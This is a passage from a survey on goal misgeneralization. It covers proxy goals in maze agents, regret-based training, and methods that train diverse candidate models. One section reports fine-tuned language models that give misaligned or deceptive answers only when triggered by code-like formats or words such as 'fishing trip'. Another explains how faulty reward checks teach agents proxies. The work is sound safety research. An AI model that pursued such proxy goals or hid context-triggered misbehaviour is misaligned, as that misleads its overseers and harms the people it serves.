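Developers often discover that an agent has learned a proxy only after training it, and would like to correct it with more data. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's first goal when it trains on a second. Their agents navigated small mazes from images to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second object. This gave 108 agents, including the original 12. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps.

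The researchers tested every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first over 100 episodes. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. Brown and Young then gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents' behaviour was therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between these objects.

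Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in otherwise identical training without that feature. Adding new goals also tended to widen what an agent pursued, since agents trained on more distinct features pursued more kinds of object.

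If the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross learned to value the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger instead.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each stage of training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed target. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, the update is:

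w_new = w_old + φ · (T − φ · w_old) / ‖φ‖²

Here w lists the values of the features, φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other, and T is the target. The difference T − φ · w_old is what training still has to add, and it is shared equally between the goal's features. With T = 1 and all values starting at zero, the equation gives these results:

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
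|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the second stage never reduces the values of blue and diamond because neither feature is present in that stage. In the last two rows, red already supplies half of the target when the second stage begins, so the new shape gains little value. Reversing the stages gives the other shape the higher value.

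The trained agents showed strong order effects of this kind only when the two goals shared a feature, and these effects were a small part of the total variation. Brown and Young fitted the full model to a larger set of 298 agents, with an error of 0.151. The error was 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of the stages, 0.204 for one that considered only the last stage, and 0.368 for uniform guessing. An agent's whole training history therefore mattered a great deal, but the order of the stages usually mattered much less.

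This suggests that adding later examples of the right behaviour is not enough to correct a learned proxy. Most of Brown and Young's second stages taught a new goal and gave the agent no reason to abandon the old one. A correction for CoinRun would put the coin and the end wall in different places in the same level, so that running to the wall reduces the agent's reward. Their model covers a similar case, a maze that also contains a distracting object. Training then lowers the value of the distractor's features by an amount that depends on how likely the agent is to go to it. This predicts that late correction can work if the proxy is present as an alternative to the goal, but that the corrective effect will weaken once the agent stops choosing the proxy in those levels. Brown and Young did not test such a correction on an agent that had learned a proxy. They also trained each agent only once,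 and used a single type of network and training algorithm.

On average, shape influenced the agents more than colour did, the reverse of the earlier maze test, in which an agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross mainly followed the shape, while one trained on a red diamond mainly followed the colour. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature. A designer therefore can't rely on a general rule about whether networks prefer colour or shape to decide what to vary.

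### Mixing good examples into language-model training

Language models provide another test of whether good examples can outweigh bad ones. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as answers containing insecure code, it may also start to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This differs from pure goal misgeneralization because the training examples themselves are wrong, but both concern how far behavior learned in training extends.

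In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question once in the ordinary way and once with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

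| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, ordinary format | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, ordinary format | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Adding only 10% harmless chat made the models look almost entirely safe on the ordinary questions. Even with 80% harmless chat, more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned when the format resembled code.

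A second experiment used training data in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was harmless. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The model could learn either of two behaviors that fit the mixed training data about equally well: writing insecure code in coding tasks and behaving well otherwise, or behaving badly whenever the context looks like code. Harmless chat examples do little to distinguish these, even in large numbers, because both behaviors produce good answers in chat. Extra CoinRun levels with the coin beside the wall have the same limitation. An ordinary question in a code-like format, paired with a good answer, would count against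 the second behavior.

Varying the wording within one context did not remove the problem either. In another dataset, users asked for insecure code for legitimate educational purposes, which they described in many different ways. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt also described an educational purpose. For GPT-4o, the rate with such prompts was only 0.3%.

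Adding the harmless chat afterwards worked better. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. After all 10,000, misaligned answers had almost disappeared on the ordinary questions and had fallen to 0.41% in the code format. That was still about ten times the ordinary rate, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. This result is more encouraging for late correction than Brown and Young's, though the mixed and sequential experiments may not have used comparable amounts of data.

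Earlier safety training can also limit how far misalignment spreads. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that rewarding reasoning models for incorrect answers in narrow subjects during reinforcement learning made them misaligned more broadly. The effect was substantially stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also received safety training. This difference did not appear with supervised fine-tuning on incorrect answers. The paper suggests that a model's initial behaviour may matter more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own outputs. A good goal might therefore persist through later training for the same reason that a proxy is hard to remove.

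These comparisons varied the amount of good data, its timing, or whether a model had safety training at all, so they do not isolate the effect of the data's breadth. A test of breadth would compare ordinary chat data with a set that has the same number of examples but also covers code formats and other unusual contexts.

### Varying features that nobody suspects

In the CoinRun and maze experiments, the researchers knew the proxy and therefore knew what to vary. Langosco and colleagues created the failure by fixing the coin's position, then reduced it by randomizing that position. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a generator written to produce levels that distinguish two named goals. Identifying the proxy is much of the problem, and a designer who has not done so may put the same effort into varying enemies and backgrounds instead of the coin's position.

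A designer can vary many features of the training environment without knowing which of them matter. If a level generator picks the coin's position, the wall's colour and the background independently each time, it breaks the link between the reward and any one of them, even if nobody guessed that the agent would rely on position. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that, in practice, simulators and learned world models allow training in a very wide range of situations.

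Independent randomization also lets a single level count against all the suspected proxies at once. Suppose instead that a designer can make only 2% of the training levels corrective by hand and suspects 20 different proxies. If each corrective level targets one proxy, each proxy gets only 0.1% of the levels, well below the thresholds that ordinary training needed in all three grid worlds.

However, a generator can vary only what its designer has made adjustable, and the standard CoinRun training levels did not vary the coin's position. The maze with the growing cheese region shows that even varying the right feature may not be enough if the range is too narrow. And since the researchers knew the proxies in advance, these experiments are only indirect evidence that broad variation works against unknown ones.

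The designer must also decide which changes should not affect the goal. In the maze with the yellow line, randomizing the line's colour while still rewarding the agent for reaching it would teach the agent to go to lines, whereas randomizing the shape would teach it to go to yellow things. The choice of what to vary determines the goal, much as the choice of environment labels determines which features IRM treats as unstable.

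Finally, the reward has to remain correct in the unusual levels. It does in CoinRun, so every displaced coin provides a reliable correction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is also correct in their distinguishing levels, but warn that practical reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases. If human raters or a learned reward model also favoured an agent for reaching the end of the level, training with the coin moved would reinforce running past it.

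## Searching for the situations that separate the goals

A designer can run an algorithm that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could earn, and train the agent on those, without deciding in advance which features to vary. An agent that pursues a proxy falls far short in distinguishing levels, so the search should find them even if nobody has guessed the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for goal misgeneralization and tested it in the three grid worlds where ordinary training needed 1% to 10% distinguishing levels.

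### The minimax regret objective

Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. V(π, θ) is again the intended reward that policy π earns in level θ:

G(π, θ) = (maximum over π′ of V(π′, θ)) − V(π, θ)

Minimax expected regret is a training objective that sets the policy against an adversary, an algorithm that chooses the levels:

minimize over π: the maximum over Λ of G(π, Λ)

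Λ can be any probability distribution over the available levels, and G(π, Λ) is the policy's average regret under it. The formula contains the intended reward but not the proxy reward, so the designer doesn't have to identify the proxy or specify it to the algorithm. Like Group DRO, the objective focuses on the worst case, but over individual levels instead of labelled groups.

Theorem 2 of the same paper covers any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. Under every deployment distribution over the same levels, such a policy earns an average intended reward within ε of the best possible. The proof is short:

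1. If a policy can see which level it is in, it can act optimally in every one. Its worst-case regret is then zero, so zero is the lowest achievable value.
2. A policy within ε of that value has an average regret of at most ε under the worst distribution of levels.
3. Deployment cannot be worse than the worst distribution, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε.

This bound does not depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels in training. It also does not depend on inductive bias, because it holds for every policy that meets the objective. If the adversary finds only a distribution whose regret is within δ of the worst, the bound loosens to ε + δ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal under every possible distribution must meet the objective to within ε. The difficulty is getting a training method to meet the objective.

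### Why a proxy-seeker attracts distinguishing levels

In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that reaches the cheese in d steps earns 0.999^(d − 1). Suppose a policy always takes the shortest route to the corner and stays there. It would have these regrets in three example mazes:

| Maze | Best possible reward | Reward of the corner-seeker | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0 |
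| Cheese in a side passage, 10 steps away | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Cheese walled off from the mouse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 1% of the training mazes are of the second kind and the rest are of the first, the policy's average regret is only about 0.01. An adversary that selects only the second kind raises the average to 0.991, and going to the corner then loses reward in every maze the agent trains on. As the agent learns to fetch the cheese from side passages, its regret there falls, and the adversary switches to whichever mazes now have the highest regret. Those might have the cheese in some other unfamiliar place or just be hard to navigate, because the adversary selects for high regret whether it comes from a wrong goal or a missing skill.

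The third maze shows why the adversary maximizes regret instead of looking for low rewards. No policy can earn anything when the cheese is walled off, so an adversary that looked for low rewards would choose such mazes all the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary. For most values of α, about 80% of the mazes it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes from the generator that puts the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

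### Prioritized level replay and ACCEL

The search methods come from unsupervised environment design, a line of research that began with *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Its first method, PAIRED, trains a network to build levels in which one agent does much better than another. Researchers developed these methods to make agents more capable in unfamiliar levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied two of the later ones to goal misgeneralization.

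The first is a robust version of prioritized level replay (PLR), which Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, describe. It does not build levels itself but selects from those that a generator produces:

1. Draw a batch of new levels from the generator. Run the current policy on them without updating it, and estimate its regret in each level.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimated regret in a buffer, which held 4,096 levels in the grid-world experiments.
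3. In some rounds, draw levels from the buffer instead. Train the policy on them and update their regret estimates.
4. Repeat, choosing at random in each round whether to draw new levels or replay old ones.

Replay favours levels with high estimated regret and levels whose estimates are old. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that favouring levels with old estimates limits how outdated the estimates become as the policy changes.

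The policy never trains on levels fresh from the generator, so it learns from less data than it could. Jiang and colleagues justify this with a result about equilibrium, a state in which neither the policy nor the adversary could do better by changing alone. If a share q of training used random levels, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium could exceed the optimum by up to 2q times the range of possible rewards. Setting q to zero removes this gap. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

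*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds a step after each replay. ACCEL makes small random edits to the levels the policy has just played, estimates the regret of the edited levels, and puts those with high regret in the buffer. This works only if similar levels tend to have similar regret.

In the main grid-world experiments, ACCEL made 12 edits to each level. In Cheese in the Corner, these edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but not the cheese. ACCEL could therefore edit one distinguishing level into many, but it had to draw the first one. This multiplication matters most when distinguishing levels are very rare. With the settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues list, ACCEL would draw roughly 1.6 million new levels during a run of 200 million training steps. At the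 smallest positive share they tested, 0.001%, only about 16 of those would be distinguishing.

### Two estimates of regret

Both methods depend on how much reward the agent could have earned in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of determining this amount, and in both they subtracted from it the current policy's average reward in that level.

The sampled estimator uses the highest reward the agent has earned in that level. It needs no knowledge of the game, but it can miss the levels that matter most because it depends on the agent succeeding at least once by accident. If the cheese is in a side passage that the mouse has never reached, the highest reward is zero and so is the estimated regret, just as if the cheese were walled off. If the mouse then wanders into the passage after 40 steps and earns 0.962, but its average reward in the level remains close to zero, the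 estimate rises to nearly 0.962 and the level can enter the buffer.

The exact estimator solves each level with a separate program. For the two cheese tasks, it finds the shortest path to the cheese. For Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included this estimator to simulate better estimators than those now available, since a designer who could solve every level exactly would have less need to train an agent.

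### Results in the three grid worlds

In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of search method and estimator prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. Some combinations also worked at smaller shares. ACCEL with the exact estimator was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested.

The sampled estimator failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse with it than ordinary training did. Distinguishing levels in that task have ten keys but only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance, and the estimator underestimates the achievable reward. This was also the only task in which the adversary did not select distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. ACCEL's edits seem to have made the problem worse, probably by multiplying levels that the estimator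 had wrongly rated highly. The same estimator harmed PLR less.

Regret-based training was also less sensitive to how prominent the proxy was. In Cheese on a Dish, the extra grids for the dish hampered ordinary training but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The adversary continued to select distinguishing levels about as often as before.

In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues limited how far the cheese could be from the corner in the distinguishing levels used for training, then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents given ordinary training did badly at every limit. The regret-based methods increased the share of these less informative levels, and in some cases this was enough for agents to find cheese far from the corner.

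These successes are averages over test levels, while Theorem 2 guarantees good performance in every level. To look for exceptions, the researchers took one trained agent from each configuration and moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze. Some agents that did well on average still did poorly at some positions, which suggests that the search had not fully met the minimax objective. The search also roughly doubled training time on the two cheese tasks, from 40 minutes to about 80, because the agent had to play extra levels for the adversary to rate.

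### When the generator never separates the goals

At α = 0, PLR has no distinguishing levels to replay and the main version of ACCEL has none to copy, so both fail for the same reason as ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried an ACCEL variant whose final edit moved the cheese to a random position in the two cheese tasks and randomly made either keys or chests scarce in Keys and Chests. This variant filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0, with either estimator.

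The edit supplied the missing information. For this, the designer had to make the cheese's position adjustable, but didn't have to know that the agent would head for the corner. A designer who could do that could also randomize the position in the generator, and ordinary training would then probably be enough. Regret-based search is more useful when levels that distinguish the goals are possible but rare, or when there are too many adjustable features to cover evenly.

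In two other variants, edits moved the cheese away from the corner only with probability α. These variants were weaker than the main version because editing a distinguishing level often put the cheese back in the corner, so the level no longer separated the goals.

### Later work on estimating regret

Computing exact regret requires the optimal policy for each level, which is rarely available. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method, FARR, that trains a separate policy to solve every level it needs to rate. This requires a lot of compute when each policy takes a long time to train.

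Regret estimates that take less compute can be poor. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common ones on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. The estimates tended to track the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so training spent much of its time on levels the agent had already mastered. Regret itself worked well in settings where they could calculate it. They suspect that the critic's predictions of future reward made the estimates poor. The sampled estimator in the grid worlds avoids that particular problem because it uses measured rewards.

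Rutherford and colleagues instead select levels by "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and selecting levels by it beat the regret-based methods in four navigation and grid-world domains. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses it. But a proxy-seeking agent might never succeed in a distinguishing level, which would make the score zero. If the agent reached the cheese by accident in 2% of attempts, the score would be about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a level it solves half the time. Its regret in the distinguishing level would still be close to the maximum. A method that improves skills faster could therefore be worse at correcting goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think learnability might also help but did not test it.

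*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regret estimator that can give a high score to a failed attempt. At each point on the agent's path, it adds the reward collected so far to the critic's prediction of future reward. The highest of these sums is a rough lower bound on what a better policy could earn. If an agent walks up to the goal and then turns away, that attempt would therefore get a high regret estimate.

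They tested it in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocked the only route, so the agent had to fetch a key. Such mazes were rare among those generated, much as distinguishing levels are. PLR did extremely poorly with the two older estimates but much better with the new one. Selecting by learnability also did poorly. In larger mazes, both PLR and ACCEL fell well behind a trained generator that built each maze as the agent explored it, because random generation seldom produced a maze that needed the key. Training with the trained generator took about four times as long.

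These experiments measured skill, but the estimator's dependence on the critic could matter more for goals. The critic may overrate unsolvable levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. A distinguishing level that a proxy-seeker always fails would also score zero. The critic may also have learned a proxy of its own, as it did in CoinRun. *TRACED* (2025) tightens the theoretical bound on the estimate's error by adding a term for errors in predicting how the environment will change, but the estimate still depends on the critic.

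### Hidden information

Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and opening either door ends the episode. The agent can do no better than guess, so its regret stays at about 0.5 however long it trains. An adversary that maximizes regret will keep choosing this task over a level where the agent pursues a proxy and has a regret of 0.4.

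*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall in this way and proposes a refined objective that lets the agent keep improving elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their own theorem to hidden information by adding the difference in unavoidable regret to the bound. In this example, this adds 0.5 for a deployment distribution with no hidden doors, so an agent could pursue a seriously flawed proxy goal and still satisfy the guarantee. They suggest a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' as a remedy, but did not test it on goal misgeneralization.

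### Whether the method can leave the simulator

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can train the agent in the distinguishing levels that the search finds. A maze program can move the cheese thousands of times a second, but a company training a warehouse robot cannot rearrange the warehouse for every test. The company would need a simulator or a learned world model, a network that predicts what the agent would observe next. Mead and colleagues suggest using a regret estimate to guide such a model to generate difficult situations directly. Whether these would include situations that separate the goals depends on what the model can represent. The guarantee covers only the available levels, and a model trained on recordings in which the coin is always beside the wall may never produce a coin anywhere else.

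Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about this in the long run, because more capable AI systems should also make more capable adversaries. Better search would help with rare levels, but it would not correct a wrong reward.

For language-model agents, an environment can be software, which makes new ones easier to produce. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) applies regret to generated problems and describes several systems that write their own training tasks. Self-Challenging agents pair each task with a program that checks the result. Agent World Model uses language models to build simulated applications with a database, tools and success criteria, then corrects the faulty parts. ZeroGUI generates tasks from what is on a computer's screen and has a vision-language model judge from screenshots whether the agent succeeded.

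These systems could supply the variety that a regret-based search needs, but their rewards are less certain than in a maze because they come from generated checks or another model's judgement. For the agent that might learn to predict an engineer's verdict on code instead of judging the code itself, the search needs to find tasks with flaws that the engineer would miss. If the automatic check misses the same flaws, the agent earns full reward for the wrong answer and its measured regret is zero, so the search skips these tasks.

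A check that wrongly rewards the proxy could do more damage, because the search amplifies rare reward errors as readily as rare levels that distinguish the goals. Suppose one maze in 10,000 wrongly rewards the mouse for reaching the corner when the cheese is somewhere else. This would hardly affect ordinary training. But a mouse that had learned to fetch the cheese would get no reward in the faulty mazes, so its measured regret there would be close to 1. The adversary would keep selecting those mazes, and the mouse would learn to go to the corner.

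## Learning several candidate goals and asking which is meant

Regret-based search cannot help if no available level separates the intended goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that designers may then need different assumptions, and point to work in which an agent asks an expert for help. The agent cannot identify the intended goal from more rewards of the same kind, but a single answer from someone who knows that goal is sometimes enough.

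Disambiguation means using extra information of this kind to choose between interpretations that fit the training data equally well. The hard part is finding the right question, because an ordinary network learns one interpretation and gives no sign that another would fit equally well. Several methods therefore train a set of models that interpret the same data differently, and leave the choice between them until later.

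*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) explains the advantage of choosing among candidate models after training. Generalizing beyond the training distribution always requires information that the training examples lack. IRM needs this information during training, as an environment label on every example. If the candidates already exist, the designer needs only enough information to pick one, and it can take almost any form, such as a few labelled examples or an expert's inspection of the features each model uses.

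### How DivDis makes two heads disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method named DivDis. It uses one neural network with several output layers, or heads, each of which makes its own prediction. The method works as follows:

1. Collect labelled training data, and unlabelled data from the deployment environment.
2. Train every head to predict the training labels.
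3. At the same time, penalize each pair of heads if their predictions on the unlabelled data are statistically related.
4. Obtain labels for a few of the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The training objective is:

minimize over all heads: Σᵢ R(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ D(fᵢ)

R(fᵢ) is the average loss of head i on the labelled data, and the second sum runs over pairs of heads. D(fᵢ) is an optional penalty on a head whose overall mix of answers on the unlabelled data is far from the expected mix, which stops a head from giving the same answer to everything. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions:

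I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled examples on which head i answers a and head j answers b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. The sum covers all pairs of answers, and it is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

Suppose that every training photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and that the first head uses only the ground. The unlabelled set has 100 photographs, 25 for each combination of animal and ground. The table gives the mutual information for four rules the second head might follow.

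| Second head's rule | Photographs on which the heads agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Use the ground | 100 | 0.69 |
| Use the animal in half of the mismatched photographs and the ground in all others | 75 | 0.13 |
| Use the animal | 50 | 0 |
| Give the opposite of the first head's answer | 0 | 0.69 |

The first three rules fit the training photographs perfectly, so the labels give no reason to prefer any of them. With λ₁ = 10, a value that Lee and colleagues used in several experiments, the second head receives a penalty of 6.9 for copying the first and no penalty for using the animal. The last rule shows why they did not simply reward disagreement, since a head that always contradicts the first one still uses the ground.

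After this procedure, the designer still has to find out which head is right. A single labelled photograph of a cow on sand is enough, because the heads classify it differently.

### How many labels the choice needs

Lee and colleagues call the selection in step 4 active querying. They also consider labelling a random sample, which the designer can do in advance, and prove a bound for it. If N heads have error rates on the deployment data and the best head beats the second best by Δ, the number of random labels that is enough to identify the best head with probability 1 − δ is:

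m = 2 · (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

In the example, the animal head makes no errors on the unlabelled photographs and the ground head is wrong on half, so Δ = 0.5. For 95% confidence, the formula gives 36 labels. Using 100 heads with the same gap raises this only to 67, but reducing the gap between two heads to 0.1 raises it to 877. Active querying can need far fewer labels than random querying. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, active querying needed one label to pick the better head, while random querying needed about 32.

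A person can sometimes choose between the heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction, to one training image. Both heads gave the same answer, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew the task was to recognize vehicles could pick the right head. In a maze, a person would need to see whether an agent's choice depends on the cheese or the corner.

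### Results when the misleading feature fits perfectly

Lee and colleagues modified standard datasets so that a misleading feature predicted every training label. In Waterbirds, for example, they removed all training images of birds on mismatched backgrounds. This is the supervised equivalent of putting the coin beside the wall in every level. DivDis had two heads and used 16 labels to choose between them. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

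| Task and misleading feature | Random guessing | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, whether the mouth is open: lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, attractiveness: smiling | 50.0% | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI, whether one sentence follows from another: negative words | 33.3% | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

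ERM and Group DRO did not have the unlabelled images, and Group DRO had no rare group to emphasize, so the comparison favours DivDis. In a closer comparison, other methods also received labelled examples from the deployment data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with four labels beat both ERM and last-layer retraining with 128. Group DRO still did better than DivDis on another CelebA task, with 83.7% against 67.1%.

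The labels alone do not explain the gain. When Lee and colleagues trained two ordinary networks on Waterbirds from different random starting weights and chose between them in the same way, worst-group accuracy was 36.0%. Presumably both networks had learned to use the background, so neither was a good candidate.

The method's settings were also easier to tune than those in DomainBed. On Waterbirds, values of λ₁ and λ₂ that gave high accuracy on held-out training data also tended to give high worst-group accuracy in deployment. The designer could therefore choose them without deployment labels, but still needed some to choose the head.

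DivDis had mixed results on natural data. In chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.) The improvement was larger on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy in an unseen hospital. The best domain-adaptation method in the comparison reached 86.7%, and CORAL reached 77.9%.

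### D-BAT and disagreement on each example

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way, and the second must fit the training labels while disagreeing with the first on each unlabelled example. For two classes, the penalty on an example x is:

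A(x) = −log [ p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. Suppose the first network is 90% sure that a photograph shows a cow. If the second is also 90% sure of a cow, the penalty is 1.71. If it is 90% sure of a camel, the penalty is 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Two binary features both match the label throughout training, the first model uses one of them, and the unlabelled data evenly cover all the combinations missing from training. The second model then uses the other feature. The proof depends on examples in which the features differ, so unlabelled data that repeat the training correlation would not be enough.

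The next table gives the accuracy of ERM and the better of two D-BAT models. In the last column, the unlabelled data came from a different source than the test data.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each with its own colour in training | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | Not tested |
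| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

(Pagliardini and colleagues trained on fewer digits for the 90.1%, and ERM scored 27.1% there. ERM also scored 51.7% in the corresponding Office-Home test, so D-BAT gained nothing.)

The result for coloured digits is not comparable with IRM's 66.9% on Colored MNIST, because colour fitted the training labels better than shape did there, whereas both fitted perfectly here. This matters because these methods look for alternatives among models that already fit the data. Lee and colleagues say that DivDis will not produce a diverse set if only one solution can reach a low training loss. Standard CoinRun suits these methods because both goals earn full reward.

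The last column suggests that a designer without deployment data can still benefit from data that break the correlation, even if they do not look much like deployment. The unlabelled images for the coloured digits showed digits that appeared in neither training nor testing, in random colours, and those for Camelyon17 came from a different hospital. However, D-BAT lost much of its gain on the cars and trucks when the unlabelled photographs showed frogs, cats and other things instead.

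D-BAT also needed labels at the end, to choose between models. In the tests with digits, Pagliardini and colleagues chose the better model by its accuracy on a labelled validation set in which the misleading feature was random. They did not measure how few labels would be enough.

### Comparing gradients instead of predictions

Teney and colleagues encourage diversity without unlabelled data. They measure how each model's output would respond to a small change in its input features, which is the gradient of the output, and penalize pairs of models whose gradients point the same way:

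minimize over all models: Σᵢ R(gᵢ) + λ · Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

The second sum covers all pairs of models and all training examples, and h is the vector of features the models receive. If h had one number for colour and one for shape, a model that used only colour might have the gradient (1, 0). Pairing it with a copy of itself would give a penalty of 1, and pairing it with a model whose gradient is (0, 1) would give none.

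Their hardest test used images made of four blocks, each from a different dataset and each able to predict the label perfectly in training. All 32 ordinary networks used only the handwritten digit and scored at chance on the other three blocks. In a collection of 96 models trained with the gradient penalty, one scored 84.7% using house numbers, one scored 71.7% using clothing and one scored 61.7% using photographs. The best possible scores for this type of network were 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%.

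Gains on more realistic images were small. On PACS, the best of 64 models averaged 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for the best of 64 ordinary networks. Teney and colleagues picked the best model by its test accuracy, so these figures show what a perfect choice would achieve. They argue that this is fair because their contribution is the set of candidates, but a designer would still need some way to choose among them.

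Other researchers had less success with this penalty. Lee and colleagues got 33.4% accuracy on the worst group in their modified Waterbirds with two models, about the same as with an ordinary pair. When they doubled the width and height of the four-block images, their implementation found only the digit. Pagliardini and colleagues also found that pairs trained this way failed to capture both features. They suggest that two networks can have gradients at right angles while using the same information, and that many more models may be necessary. The table compares the three methods.

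| Method | What it penalizes | Unlabelled data needed | How the researchers chose a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Statistical dependence between predictions | Yes | Usually 16 labels |
| D-BAT | Agreement on each example | Yes | Labelled validation data |
| Teney and colleagues | Gradients that point the same way | No | Accuracy on test data |

DivDis and D-BAT are forms of domain adaptation when their unlabelled data come from deployment. If the designer first sees a displaced coin after release, these methods cannot prevent the first failures.

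### When the intended goal is not among the candidates

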